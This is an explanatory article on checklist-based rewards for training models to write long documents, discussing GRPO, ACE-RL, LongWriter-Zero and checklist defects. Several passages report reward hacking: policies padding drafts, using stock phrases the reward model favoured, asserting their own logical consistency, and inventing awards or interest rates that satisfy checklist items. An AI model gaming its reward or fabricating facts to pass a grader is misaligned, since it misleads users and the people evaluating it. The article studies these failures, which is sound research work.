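# Checklists of verifiable criteria as rewards for training models to write long documents

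## How written work is scored in training, and why long documents are difficult

A large language model writes by predicting one token (a word or a piece of a word) after another. Developers first train it on a large amount of existing text and then teach it to follow instructions. In much of this second stage, the model writes its own answers, and each answer receives a score, called the reward, that determines how the model changes. The reward is easy to define for a mathematics problem but hard to define for a report, a story or a legal brief of several thousand words. One way to address this difficulty is to use a checklist of criteria for a particular instruction, most of them yes-or-no questions. Many papers call this list a rubric. Each criterion is an item, and the model or program that decides whether a document meets an item is the verifier.

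Developers had tried several other ways of scoring written work before they turned to checklists, and all of them feed the same training procedure.

### From a score to an update

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, receives an instruction and writes a draft, which papers call a rollout. A program or a second model scores the draft, and an optimizer then slightly adjusts the policy's parameters to make drafts like the high-scoring ones more likely and drafts like the low-scoring ones less likely. Lambert's online textbook chapter *Reinforcement Learning* describes this loop as a slow process that often runs for thousands or millions of batches.

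A raw score of 0.7 does not tell the optimizer which way to push. It needs a comparison, and the usual one is the advantage, a measure of how good a draft is relative to the average. Older methods train an extra network, often about as large as the policy, to estimate what score to expect. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the policy writes several drafts for the same instruction and the group's own average serves as the standard. If *m* is the mean of the group's rewards and *s* their standard deviation, a draft *i* with reward $R_i$ has the advantage

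$$A_i = \frac{R_i - m}{s}$$

Suppose the policy writes four reports on a town's flood defences and they score 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.224, so the advantages are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Training makes the first two reports more likely and the last two less likely. The full method also limits how much one update can change the policy, and it can penalise drift from a fixed reference copy.

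Now suppose the scores are 0.63, 0.61, 0.59 and 0.57. The gaps are a tenth as large as before, but so is the standard deviation, so the four advantages are the same. If those small gaps are only scoring noise, they change the policy as much as real differences in quality would.

If all four drafts score 0.6, every numerator is zero. Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, as *ReMaRL* (2026) does with GRPO, so every advantage is also zero. The policy learns nothing from the group, however long the drafts took to write. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open training system, reports that such groups become more common during training because the policy answers more problems correctly in every sample. Its remedy is to keep sampling until the batch contains only groups with mixed results. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*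 (2026) points out that groups in which every answer is wrong are just as useless. For the same reason, a scorer who gives every competent draft 8 out of 10 is of little use for training on written work, even if 8 is a fair mark.

Length adds another difficulty, because the basic form of GRPO gives every token in a draft the same advantage. If a 3,000-word report scores above its group's average, training reinforces all of its several thousand tokens, so an invented statistic is reinforced along with the clear structure. Training on many groups may correct this, but only if the score penalises invented statistics.

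*Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO; Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) trains on comparisons without this loop. It starts from pairs of responses in which people have marked the better one, and adjusts the model so that the preferred response becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. The adjustment is larger when the model currently ranks the pair in the wrong order. DPO needs no separate scoring model and no new drafts during training.

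### Three sources of the score

The most dependable reward is an exact check. In mathematics, a program compares the policy's final answer with the known one. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), for example, defines the reward as 1 if the two are equivalent and 0 otherwise. For code, the program can run tests. In *LongWriter-Zero*, Wu, Bai and colleagues (2025) consider such rules generally infeasible for open-ended writing. A program can count a report's words and headings, but there is no answer key for the rest, and two excellent reports on the same question may have no sentences in common.

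A reward model scores responses using people's past choices instead of an answer key. Annotators (or another AI) pick the better of two responses to the same instruction. Developers then train a model to give each response a score, so that the difference between two scores predicts the choice. In Rafailov and colleagues' version, the probability that people prefer the first response is σ(*r*₁ − *r*₂), where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the two scores and σ is the logistic function. Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a lead of one point means about 73%. This method works for anything that people can compare, but the model learns to reward any trait that preferred responses tend to have, which may include polish or expert-sounding vocabulary as well as merit.

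The third option is to ask a general-purpose language model to score the draft, say from 1 to 10. This judge needs no special training, and the prompt can mention anything the developer cares about. However, *Writing-RL* (Lei, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes scores for single responses as poor at telling drafts apart and relatively high in variance. Both properties make them a poor fit for the GRPO calculation above.

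Reward models and judge scores both give a holistic judgement, a single verdict on the whole document with no separate scoring of criteria. For a 3,000-word report, that verdict has to cover whether the report answers the question, includes everything essential, gets its figures right, reaches a conclusion that follows from the body, and is easy to read. A report often has some of these qualities and lacks others. A graceful report with two false figures and a dull, accurate one might both get a 7, and the score gives the developer and the optimizer no information about why.

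Training also steadily pushes a policy to exploit any gap between the score and the quality of the writing. Reward hacking occurs when the measured reward rises while the quality it stands for stays the same or gets worse.

### Holistic, analytic and yes/no criteria

Teachers and examiners had to choose between giving written work one mark or several long before AI researchers did. Coffman and Kurfman (1966), in *Single Score Versus Multiple Score Reading of the American History Advanced Placement*, had four readers mark an essay question from a 1962 examination to compare the effects of giving each paper one score or three. AI research has adopted educators' vocabulary largely unchanged.

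Memorial University's *Types of Rubrics* describes holistic scoring as applying all the criteria together to assign one score, without specific feedback on the parts. In analytic scoring, the grader scores each part separately. Syracuse University's *Analytic Rubrics* gives thesis, analysis, organization, evidence and mechanics as typical dimensions, each with its own scale. The grader adds up the scores and can give some dimensions more weight. Students learn what to improve, but the scheme takes longer to write and use. East Carolina University treats checklists as separate from both, with only a simple rating for each criterion. Educators often reserve the word "rubric" for schemes that describe several levels of performance, but AI papers mostly use it without this distinction.

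In their survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) extend the sequence to language models and add a finer level, which they call atomic. An atomic criterion is a minimal yes/no proposition, so the evaluator decides whether it is true instead of judging degree. For the flood report, an evaluator would rate the whole report from 1 to 10 under a holistic scheme, give its use of evidence a mark out of 5 under an analytic one, and check whether it states the cost of raising the river wall under an atomic one.

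That last question is much easier to answer consistently, and a "no" points to a specific fault. But it is also much narrower, and a document can pass many such questions and still be poor, as later evidence on checklists confirms.

### How developers trained long writing before checklists

The first obstacle was getting models to write at length. In *LongWriter*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked eight models for articles of up to 30,000 words, and all of them stopped at around 2,000. They traced this limit to fine-tuning, in which a model learns by imitating sample responses. They trained three models on versions of one fine-tuning dataset that excluded responses longer than 500, 1,000 and 2,000 words, and the models' longest outputs were about 600, 900 and 1,800 words respectively.

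To fix this, they generated longer samples. OpenAI's GPT-4o first planned each document paragraph by paragraph, with a word count for each paragraph, and then wrote the paragraphs in order, using the earlier text as input. This produced 6,000 documents of 2,000 to 32,000 words, and models trained to imitate them could write more than 10,000 words in a single response. On instructions that called for at least 4,000 words, a model with nine billion parameters scored 80.3 out of 100 for matching the requested length, while the same model trained without the new samples scored 0. Its quality score, as judged by GPT-4o, rose from 71.9 to 77.3.

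So imitation works, especially for length, but it requires a supply of finished long documents and cannot favor good ones over mediocre ones. GPT-4o's documents sometimes restated earlier paragraphs or summarized too often, and nothing in imitation training discourages a model from copying those habits. Wu and colleagues object that imitation limits quality to the level of the model that wrote the samples, and that learning to reproduce a text gives no explicit signal about properties of the whole, such as coherence. Bai and colleagues had themselves gone beyond imitation by adding DPO. They sampled four outputs for each of about 4,000 writing instructions, scored them, and paired the best with one of the other three at random. In a manual comparison, people preferred the resulting model to the earlier one 58% of the time.

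Wu and colleagues did without sample documents and applied GRPO to a base model of 32 billion parameters, with three rewards:

- The length reward relied on another model's estimate of a suitable range, for example 2,700 to 3,300 words for a 3,000-word essay. A draft inside the range earned 1, and a draft half as long as the lower limit earned 0.5.
- The writing reward came from a reward model that had learned from hand-labelled preferences about writing. Its purpose was to capture fluency, coherence and helpfulness.
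- The format reward required one planning section followed by one answer, and it penalised repetition, because a policy can reach a target length by writing nearly the same paragraph many times.

They calculated an advantage for each reward separately and averaged the three, so that none could dominate merely through its numerical scale.

The finished model, LongWriter-Zero, scored 8.69 out of 10 on WritingBench, a set of 1,200 writing prompts, while the same base model trained by imitation on the LongWriter documents scored 8.08. Part of that gap came from extra pretraining on 30 billion tokens of books, reports and papers, without which LongWriter-Zero scored 8.12, barely above imitation. Reinforcement learning had a clearer lead in a second test, which rates models by their wins against six rivals. Without the extra pretraining, it scored 1,221 points, against 964 for imitation. But the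 judge in that test was the model on which Wu and colleagues had built their reward model, so part of the lead may exist because both score the same kinds of writing highly. Human annotators also preferred LongWriter-Zero to two strong competitors, though they declared more ties than the automatic judge did.

The same work contains some of the clearest examples of reward hacking in prose. The policy began opening drafts with stock phrases such as "Early morning..." because the reward model reliably scored them well. It padded drafts with slightly altered copies of earlier passages, which the repetition penalty did not catch, and used sophisticated-sounding terms where the meaning did not call for them. Stronger checks reduced these habits but did not eliminate them. The reward model was also not designed to check detailed factual accuracy, which is a large omission for reports.

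Lei and colleagues had a judge model compare each draft with a reference text for the same instruction, rather than give the draft an absolute mark. The draft earned 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. The references came from four strong models and from the policy before training. Training began with the weakest reference and moved to a better one each time the policy won. Judge models tend to favour the text they read first, so the judge always read the reference before the draft. The judge's agreement with human judges was 0.75.

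One experiment suggests that a model learns more when the judge compares its draft with another text than when the judge scores each draft alone. A seven-billion-parameter model started at 83.71 on WritingBench (here on a 100-point scale). Training with individual scores raised it to 84.50, and training with pairwise comparison raised it to 86.98. The pairwise judge also had a second text to read, so the experiment does not separate the benefit of comparing from the benefit of seeing a good example.

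The choice of reference mattered a good deal. When the policy was compared with the best available reference from the start, it finished at 82.51, lower than it began. Lei and colleagues attribute this to the scarcity of wins early in training. The problem is similar to that of a group with equal scores, because if the policy loses every comparison, the reward doesn't distinguish its better outputs from its worse ones. References that the policy had written itself did nearly as well as the successful ones, at 86.80, but progress stopped once the policy could beat them easily. The data and judging cost less than one might expect. Building the data set of about 3,000 instructions took about $609 in fees and 76 GPU hours, and the judge cost about $54 per training run.

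Like the earlier methods, pairwise comparison does not isolate what a particular instruction asks for. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *ACE-RL*, give the example of a request for a 3,000-word story about a struggling young couple with an ending in the style of O. Henry, the American writer known for ironic twists. Good writing does not generally need a twist, so a reward model for fluency and coherence is unlikely to reward one, and length and format rewards do not measure it. Imitation helps only if the samples include such endings. A pairwise judge reads the instruction and may well notice that the twist is missing, but the reward is still one win or loss for the entire story, so a well-written story without the twist can beat a clumsier one that has it. ACE-RL makes each such demand a separate question for the verifier.

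## From an instruction to a reward: the ACE-RL system and its results

Before training with ACE-RL, Chen and colleagues use Qwen3-235B-A22B, a model with 235 billion parameters, to choose suitable instructions and write a checklist and a length target for each. During training, a much smaller verifier, Qwen3-8B, compares every draft with its checklist.

### Choosing instructions and writing items

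The instructions come from WildChat-1M, a large collection of real conversations between people and language models. After removing duplicates, Chen and colleagues had the large model predict whether a good answer to each request would exceed 2,000 words. They told it to consider whether the request contains enough information to answer, how much depth it needs, how broad its subject is, whether the answer would need formal sections, and whether it would need material from several outside sources. A request for a report on the causes of pollution passes, but "Read and analyze this paper" fails because the paper isn't included.

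The last consideration favours requests such as a literature review of recent gene-editing research, but Chen and colleagues describe no search tool for the policy, so it has to write such a review from memory.

The finished data set has 32,000 instructions. For each one, the large model writes a short analysis and then a list of questions, using only the instruction. Some other systems also extract items from sample drafts. The prompt specifies two to eight questions, each precise, limited to one aspect of the response and answerable on a three-level scale. The average checklist has 5.48 items.

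Some checklist items, which Chen and colleagues call explicit constraints, restate what the user asked for. One user wanted a storage layout for a home server with 17 drive bays, and the checklist includes questions on whether the design uses the two smallest disks as a mirrored boot device and avoids a type of array the user disliked. Implicit constraints cover what a sensible reader would expect without asking, such as a clear explanation of the design. The distinction is loose, since Chen and colleagues class an item about future expansion as implicit although the user had mentioned expansion.

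Implicit items matter more when a request is vague. Another user wanted to explore an imaginary theocracy in which everyone wears a collar from birth as a sign that the "god king" owns them. The model generated five questions, on the system of government, the collar's symbolic meaning, the paradox of a benign dictatorship, the fate of people who remove the collar, and wider ethical tensions. These make a decent plan for a document the user had barely sketched. But the user had also written "Do not write a story yet", and no item covers this, even though the model's analysis mentioned it. A story could therefore earn every point if it touched on the five topics.

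The questions also don't always follow the rule of one aspect each. The last question about the server covers both whether the response explains its decisions and whether it justifies them in terms of redundancy, space and cost. A draft that does only one of these presumably gets the middle rating, which doesn't show which one is missing.

The large model sets the length target last, from the finished checklist, because every item adds material that the document must contain. If the user has named a length, the prediction should follow it. Otherwise the model estimates an acceptable range no more than 2,000 wide, with endpoints that are multiples of 100 and no higher than 10,000. It counts words for English instructions and characters for Chinese ones. The average target is 2,269. The reward formula needs a single number, but Chen and colleagues do not explain how they get one from the range.

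### Scoring a draft

The verifier receives the instruction, the draft and the checklist together. It takes each item in turn, writes a short analysis that refers to particular parts of the draft, and ends with a rating of fully met, partially met or not met. These count as 1, 0.5 and 0. For a checklist of *N* items with ratings $s_i$, the checklist reward is the plain mean:

$$R_C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i$$

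Chen and colleagues present this as turning subjective evaluation into verification, but their prompt does so only partly. A draft gets the top rating only if it satisfies the item "completely and excellently", and the middle rating if it has noticeable strengths but significant room for improvement. A verifier using these definitions has to judge both whether the draft satisfies the item and how well. The items are therefore closer to short analytic scales than to the yes/no propositions of an atomic scheme.

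A separate length reward is there because models tend either to stop too early or to repeat themselves endlessly. Let *L* be the draft's length and $L_t$ the target. The relative deviation is

$$\delta = \frac{|L - L_t|}{L_t}$$

and the length reward is

$$R_L = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \delta \le \Delta \\ e^{-\alpha(\delta - \Delta)} & \text{if } \delta > \Delta \end{cases}$$

Chen and colleagues set the tolerance, Δ, to 0.2 and the rate of decay, α, to 0.5. A draft within 20% of its target earns full marks, and beyond that the reward falls gradually. The overall reward is the average of the two parts, $R = \tfrac{1}{2}(R_L + R_C)$.

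Suppose a council wants a 3,000-word report on closing a street to cars, and the checklist has five items. Draft A covers everything but gives little support for its recommendation. Draft B supports its recommendation well but omits cost and is 4,500 words long.

| | Draft A | Draft B |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence from three towns | 1 | 1 |
| A reasoned recommendation | 0.5 | 1 |
| Traders' objections | 1 | 1 |
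| Cost | 1 | 0 |
| An opening summary | 1 | 1 |
| **Checklist reward** | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Length in words | 3,300 | 4,500 |
| **Length reward** | 1 | 0.86 |
| **Overall reward** | 0.95 | 0.83 |

Draft A is 10% over the target, which is within the tolerance. Draft B is 50% over, which exceeds the tolerance by 0.3, so its length reward is $e^{-0.5 \times 0.3}$, about 0.86. Leaving out the cost takes 0.10 off Draft B's overall reward, and the extra length takes off another 0.07.

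Because all the items count equally, leaving out the opening summary would have lowered draft B's score by exactly as much as leaving out the scheme's cost. Few councillors would consider those omissions equally serious, and other systems give items unequal weights. Averaging also lets strength in one place make up for a failure in another. *RLMR*, a method for creative writing that combines a quality score with a check on constraints, prevents this by adjusting the weight of the constraint score within each group of drafts so that a draft that violates a constraint ends up with a negative advantage.

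The reward is also coarse. With five items, each given one of three ratings, the checklist reward can take only eleven values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Two reports with the same ratings and acceptable lengths get the same reward, even if one is much more pleasant to read.

### How little a short draft loses

A draft can't be more than 100% too short, so δ never exceeds 1 for short drafts, though it can for long ones. The length reward for a short draft therefore never falls below $e^{-0.5 \times 0.8}$, or about 0.67, which is what a blank page would earn. A draft of half the requested length earns 0.86 (under LongWriter-Zero's rule, half the lower limit earned 0.5), and a 600-word answer to the council's request for 3,000 words earns 0.74.

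Averaging with the checklist reward then halves the effect, so a draft can directly lose no more than about 0.17 for being short. If the verifier judged that the 600-word answer fully met all five items, the answer's overall reward would be 0.87, more than draft B gets for a report with one omission. The main safeguard against the policy learning to write 600-word reports is that the verifier is unlikely to judge that a thin paragraph on traders' objections fully meets that item.

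The formula has no such floor for drafts that are too long, and at three times the target the reward is 0.41. But Chen and colleagues cap each draft at 8,192 tokens, or roughly 6,000 English words, so a report with a 3,000-word target can hardly score below 0.65 for being too long either. The cap also makes the longest targets impossible to meet, since a 10,000-word target requires at least 8,000 words even with the tolerance.

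Because GRPO rescales the rewards within each group, these mild penalties can still have a strong effect. If 32 drafts all satisfy every item, and 31 have an acceptable length while one has 600 words, the short draft has an advantage of about −5.6. When the drafts differ on several items, those differences outweigh the length penalty. ACE-RL averages the raw rewards, so the reward that varies more within the group has more influence. LongWriter-Zero instead averages advantages computed separately for each reward.

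### The scale of training

Chen and colleagues trained each model for 200 steps with a batch size of 64 and 32 drafts per instruction. They set the learning rate to one millionth and the sampling temperature, which controls how much the drafts vary, to 1.0. They held back 480 examples for validation and omitted GRPO's optional penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model.

If the batch size counts instructions, as it usually does, one run involves 12,800 instructions, about 410,000 drafts and some 2.2 million item ratings. That volume explains why a large Qwen model writes the checklists and a smaller one, the verifier, rates the drafts. The large model writes each checklist once, so the compute it uses does not grow with the number of drafts. The verifier has to read every draft, so its size largely determines how much compute the reward takes.

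The policies were small by the standards of 2025. Three came from the Qwen2.5 series, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and two from Qwen3, with 1.7 and 4 billion. The Qwen3 models ran in "thinking" mode, writing out their reasoning before answering.

### Two tests of writing

The main test was a version of WritingBench with 1,000 instructions (the LongWriter-Zero experiments used about 1,200). Wu, Mei and colleagues (2025) built the benchmark by having two language models draft requests across six domains, from academic writing and law to literature and advertising, and 100 narrower subjects. Thirty annotators then collected source material such as financial statements and legal templates, and five experts revised or discarded requests. The average input is about 1,700 tokens, and the longest exceeds 19,000. There are 445 requests in Chinese and 555 in English. Only 222 of the 1,000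 include a length requirement, and some ask for short pieces, so the benchmark tests varied professional and creative writing more than the writing of very long documents.

Each request has its own five criteria. Claude 3.7 wrote a name, a description and a set of quality levels for each criterion, and human annotators reviewed them. A critic model, trained on about 155,000 marks given by Claude 3.7, marks the response from 1 to 10 on each criterion, and the score is the average of these marks. Wu, Mei and colleagues report that their method agrees with human judgements 84% of the time, compared with 67% and 58% for two methods that apply the same criteria to every request. Chen and colleagues multiply the scores by ten to put them on a 100-point scale.

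Arena-Write, which Wu and colleagues also used to test LongWriter-Zero, has 100 requests from real users and six existing responses to each, from models including DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A judge model compares the tested model's response with each of the six, and the score is the share of comparisons that the tested model wins.

Chen and colleagues compared ACE-RL with training the same models by imitation of the LongWriter documents and by reinforcement learning with a judge score. For the judge score, they removed the second text from Lei and colleagues' comparison prompt and had Qwen3-8B score each draft alone. Each table cell gives the WritingBench score followed by the Arena-Write win rate.

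| Model | Untrained | Imitation | Judge score | ACE-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 44.58 / 3.4% | 51.25 / 18.2% | 61.25 / 30.2% | 75.68 / 47.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 54.07 / 8.0% | 56.31 / 30.3% | 70.34 / 43.5% | 77.52 / 52.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.04 / 15.6% | 62.11 / 41.9% | 70.28 / 43.7% | 78.57 / 58.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, thinking | 69.30 / 35.6% | – | 76.07 / 54.6% | 79.88 / 58.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking | 72.43 / 38.9% | – | 79.65 / 60.2% | 82.56 / 67.7% |

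ACE-RL scores highest in every row on both tests. Its lead over training with the judge score as the reward is largest for the weakest model, at 14 points on WritingBench, and smallest for the strongest, at about 3. Training with the judge score alone produces about 60% of the total improvement over the untrained model for Qwen2.5-7B and about 70% for Qwen3-4B. So a good part of ACE-RL's improvement comes from doing reinforcement learning on writing at all, even with a crude reward.

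The improvement extends to creative writing as well as factual genres. The 7B model's score in literature and art rose from 52.96 to 77.23, the largest gain in any domain. Its lead over judge-score training was only slightly smaller there (7.7 points) than in academic writing (9.2 points).

Thinking before writing also helped. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with and without thinking, and it scored 79.88 with thinking and 76.94 without. Training narrowed the gap from about five points to about three.

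### How strong the rival methods were

The imitation baseline is weaker than it needed to be. Wu, Mei and colleagues had already trained the same Qwen2.5-7B to imitate DeepSeek-R1, using the half of 24,000 responses that their critic scored highest. This raised the model's score from 5.64 to 7.44 out of 10. On the 100-point scale, 74.4 is well above the 62.11 of the LongWriter imitation, above the judge-score training, and about four points below ACE-RL.

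That result, in turn, overstates how well imitation works, because the same critic selected the samples and scored the test. Still, the 16-point gap between imitation and ACE-RL reflects the age and selection of the LongWriter samples as much as the difference between the two methods.

For the judge-score baseline, Chen and colleagues had the judge score each text without a second text to compare it with, because their own method needs none. In Lei and colleagues' experiments, this kind of judging was weaker than pairwise judging. Chen and colleagues did not train a model with the pairwise version, so although ACE-RL beat a simple judge score, these experiments don't show whether it would beat the pairwise method.

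Chen and colleagues also do not say whether the judge-score runs included the length reward. If those runs did not, the comparison mixes two changes, replacing a single score with a checklist and adding an explicit reward for writing the right amount. Chen and colleagues do not report a run with the checklist alone or one with the length reward alone, which would have shown how much each contributes.

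WritingBench reports separate averages for its style, format and length criteria, which give indirect evidence about the source of ACE-RL's lead over the judge score. If most of that lead came from the length reward, it should be much larger on the length criteria than on the others. For Qwen2.5-7B, the lead is nearly even, at 7.6 points on style, 7.0 on format and 8.1 on length. For Qwen3-4B, it is 3.0, 3.1 and 4.7. The checklist therefore probably accounts for much of the lead. This evidence is weaker than an ablation, because a draft of adequate length also has more room to show style and structure, and a critic may score it higher on both.

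Besides splitting the judgement into items, the checklist includes the large model's analysis of what a good answer should contain, including things the user never mentioned. The judge-score model has to work out these expectations with only 8 billion parameters. To separate the two effects, one could show the judge the checklist and ask for a single overall score. If that did as well as ACE-RL, the benefit would come from the large model's analysis, and scoring the items one by one would add little.

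### Variance and the size of the verifier

Chen and colleagues attribute their results partly to the spread of the rewards. Within a group of drafts, the judge's scores had a much lower standard deviation than ACE-RL's rewards. The researchers conclude that the judge's scores could not separate good drafts from poor ones.

A wider spread of rewards helps if it means fewer tied groups, but otherwise it proves little, since noise can also widen the spread. If a verifier marks one item on a five-item checklist as fully met when it is only partially met, the checklist reward rises by 0.1. That error has nothing to do with the draft's quality, yet it may be larger than the whole range of scores from a judge that scores most drafts alike. The policies' larger improvement on tests with a different scorer is better evidence that the spread contains useful information.

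The experiments with smaller verifiers are more persuasive. With Qwen3-4B as the verifier, ACE-RL raised the 1.5B policy to 71.30 on WritingBench, compared with 61.25 when the policy was trained on scores from the 8B judge. This fits the idea that a small model can answer a specific question more easily than a general one about quality. Verifier size still mattered, since the 8B verifier raised the same policy to 75.68.

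The difference was much smaller for the Qwen3-4B policy, which scored 81.76 with the 4B verifier and 82.56 with the 8B one. This gap is probably too small to mean anything. When Wu, Mei and colleagues sampled each model's answers three times, the standard deviation of the overall score was as high as 1.1 points on a 100-point scale, and ACE-RL doesn't report how much scores vary between training runs.

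In the run that reached 81.76, the same model was both policy and verifier, a set-up that Chen and colleagues call self-reward. They suggest that models could use it to improve themselves without larger external judges. In this run, however, the checklists still came from a model with nearly 60 times as many parameters. The experiment shows that a model can usefully check its own drafts against another model's criteria, but it did not test whether a 4B model could write criteria good enough to learn from.

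### How independent the tests were

In 2025, the trained 4B model scored 82.56 on WritingBench, close to or above much larger commercial models that are now long out of date. It beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet (78.48) and GPT-4o (75.46), and fell a little short of OpenAI's o3 (85.27) and a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro (83.05). More interestingly, it also beat the model that wrote the checklists, which scored 73.63 in its ordinary mode and 81.45 with thinking. It is much harder to surpass a model by training on documents it wrote.

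One explanation is that listing what a good report needs, and checking for it, is easier than writing the report. Another is that ACE-RL trained its policy on a task very close to the test. WritingBench scores a response on five criteria written for the particular instruction, and ACE-RL rewards a draft for meeting five or six criteria of the same kind. The larger models had no such preparation, as far as Chen and colleagues know, and this alone could produce an advantage of a few points.

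The WritingBench criteria resemble the training checklists in form, but a different model wrote them, people reviewed them, and the policy never saw them in training. A high score therefore shows that the policy learned to meet demands it had to infer from a new request. It is weak evidence of qualities that lists of criteria tend to omit, because both lists would omit them.

Arena-Write should be better at catching those, since its judge compares whole texts. But Chen and colleagues used Qwen3-235B-A22B as the judge, the same model that had selected the training instructions, written the checklists and set the length targets. If that model scores some feature too highly, such as a separate heading for every point in the request, its checklists can reward that feature, and the policy can learn it and then win comparisons on Arena-Write because of it. The judge-score policy was not trained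 on this model's criteria, so some of ACE-RL's lead over it could come from using the same model to write the checklists and judge the results. The 7B model's lead of 15 percentage points is large enough that I don't expect this to explain all of it.

Chen and colleagues also ran a comparison with human readers, the natural check on both tests. On requests from Arena-Write, readers preferred the ACE-RL version of Qwen3-4B to both the untrained model and the one trained with judge scores. But the paper doesn't report the sample size, the number of annotators or how far they agreed. Arena-Write has only 100 requests, so the comparison probably used at most 100 for each pair of models. It supports the direction of the automatic results but isn't reliable evidence of their size.

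The sample responses in the paper give a more mixed impression than the scores. One user asked for help plotting a mystery in the style of the Japanese novelist Keigo Higashino, with an emphasis on logical consistency. The trained 4B model wrote a plot about a family technology company and ended with a section on its "Higashino-Style Elements", where it said that all the financial twists were realistic. The trained 7B model also ended by stating that its resolution was logically consistent. A verifier checking for logical consistency could easily take such a statement as evidence. But in the 4B model's plot, the family prosecutes the father for embezzlement, although the offences the detective has uncovered are a forged date and a secret pact to manipulate the company's finances.

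In another request, the user wanted a 600-word introduction to their own company, covering its history, ranking and honours, but didn't name the company. The trained 4B model invented one and gave it awards from *Forbes* and the World Economic Forum. These invented awards would satisfy a checklist item requiring the text to mention industry honours. Chen and colleagues print no responses from the untrained models to the same requests, so it is unclear from the samples whether training strengthened these habits or merely failed to remove them.

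## Writing the checklist: from the instruction alone or from sample drafts

ACE-RL used a large model to write each checklist from the instruction alone, and the model sometimes left out an explicit request, such as "Do not write a story yet". In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) first showed the checklist-writing model sample drafts, so that it could see how answers to an instruction go wrong. They trained models on both kinds of checklist, using a method they call Reinforcement Learning from Checklist Feedback (RLCF).

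### Good items and good lists

Viswanathan and colleagues define a checklist as a set of yes/no questions for which a response is acceptable if and only if every answer is yes. Few real lists can meet that standard. A list falls short if an acceptable response fails an item, which means the item is too strict or doesn't belong, or if an unacceptable response passes every item, which means the list is incomplete.

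A good item should therefore be natural, by which they mean that the instruction entails it, objective, so that a program or a model can check it, and atomic, so that it concerns a single aspect of the response. The list should be comprehensive. They want items that are easy to check because earlier research suggests that, in reinforcement learning, rewarding a bad response by mistake often does more harm than failing to reward a good one.

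Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, add some requirements that follow from how their verifier works. It reads the response and one item, without the original instruction, so each item has to make sense on its own and state what counts as a pass. For example, the verifier can check "The report opens with a summary of at most 200 words", but not "The report follows the requested structure", because it can't see what structure was requested. They also want the shortest list that still separates good responses from bad ones, without items that any current model would pass, because every extra item takes computation and is another chance for the verifier to make a mistake.

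Duplicates are a subtler problem than wasted effort. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, treat each item as a noisy vote on which of two responses is better. Suppose that *m* items count equally, that each leans towards the right answer by the same amount μ, and that their errors have variance σ² and correlation ρ. Their bound on the probability of a wrong verdict then becomes $e^{-\Xi/2}$, where

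$$\Xi = \frac{m\mu^2}{\sigma^2\,(1 + (m-1)\rho)}$$

If the errors are independent (ρ = 0), Ξ is ten times as large with ten items as with one. If the correlation is 0.5, it is only 1.8 times as large, and adding more items can never bring it to twice the one-item value. At that correlation, ten overlapping questions about clarity carry less information than two independent questions.

### Common defects

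Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, drew up a catalogue of nine defects from 255 expert annotations of 85 checklists, some of them from RLCF's own data. Most of the defects are easy to recognise from short examples:

| Defect | Instruction | Faulty item or list |
|---|---|---|
| Too coarse | Summarise an article | One item for being clear, accurate, comprehensive, concise and engaging |
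| Duplicated | Write an essay | Separate items for clear writing, clarity of prose and ease of understanding |
| Invented | Write a haiku about winter | At least five academic citations |
| Missing | Write a 200-word email with a subject line | Items on tone, grammar and spelling only |
| Impossible to check | Calculate the totals of 30 invoices | "Totals are correct", without the correct totals |
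| Easy to game | Make a recommendation | At least ten pros and ten cons, relevant or not |

A developer can make a coarse checklist finer by splitting items, but too much splitting can give one topic too much weight. Suppose a developer takes the five-item checklist for the council's report on closing a street to cars and replaces the item on evidence from three towns with four items, one for each town and one for the comparison between them. The list now has eight items, and evidence from other towns makes up half of a plain average instead of a fifth, although the council cares about it no more than before.

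Researchers haven't agreed on when to stop lengthening a checklist. Shen and colleagues have a model split any item that more than two of eight sample responses meet, reasoning that such an item doesn't distinguish enough between them. On one benchmark, this lengthened the average list from 7.4 items to about 20. They limit the resulting overlap by deleting near-duplicates and giving correlated items less weight. With a plain average like ACE-RL's, which doesn't reduce the weight of correlated items, the shorter lists that Tkachenko and colleagues favour seem safer.

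Invented and missing items are harder to spot because someone must first decide what belongs on the list. In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had people do this for 1,147 instructions. Two annotators independently wrote yes/no items for each instruction without seeing any responses, and a senior reviewer merged their lists. Most of the merged lists had four to six items. *RubricBench* then compares these lists with the output of five automatic methods.

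One of the five was TICK, a 2024 method by Cook and colleagues and the direct predecessor of much of this work. TICK prompts a model to turn an instruction into yes/no questions and scores a response by the share it satisfies. Its lists included only 26.3% of the items that people had written, and 74.1% of its own items matched nothing on the human lists. CheckEval, which starts from general criteria that people wrote, included the largest share of the human items among the five, at 53.8%.

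Zhang and colleagues call the unmatched items hallucinations, which is too harsh for the longer lists. If people wrote five items and a model wrote fifteen distinct ones, at least ten of the model's items would count as hallucinations, however sensible they were. List length is a weaker explanation for TICK's unmatched items, because its lists average only 6.3 items.

Some of the mismatches are serious. One user asked what the savings would be on 120,000 over 30 years and gave no interest rate. The human checklist requires the response to ask for the rate. The model's checklist checks the arithmetic under whatever rate the response assumes, so a response that makes up a rate of 3% passes and one that asks for the real rate fails. The trained ACE-RL model made the same kind of mistake when it invented a company and its awards, and a checklist like this one would have rewarded it.

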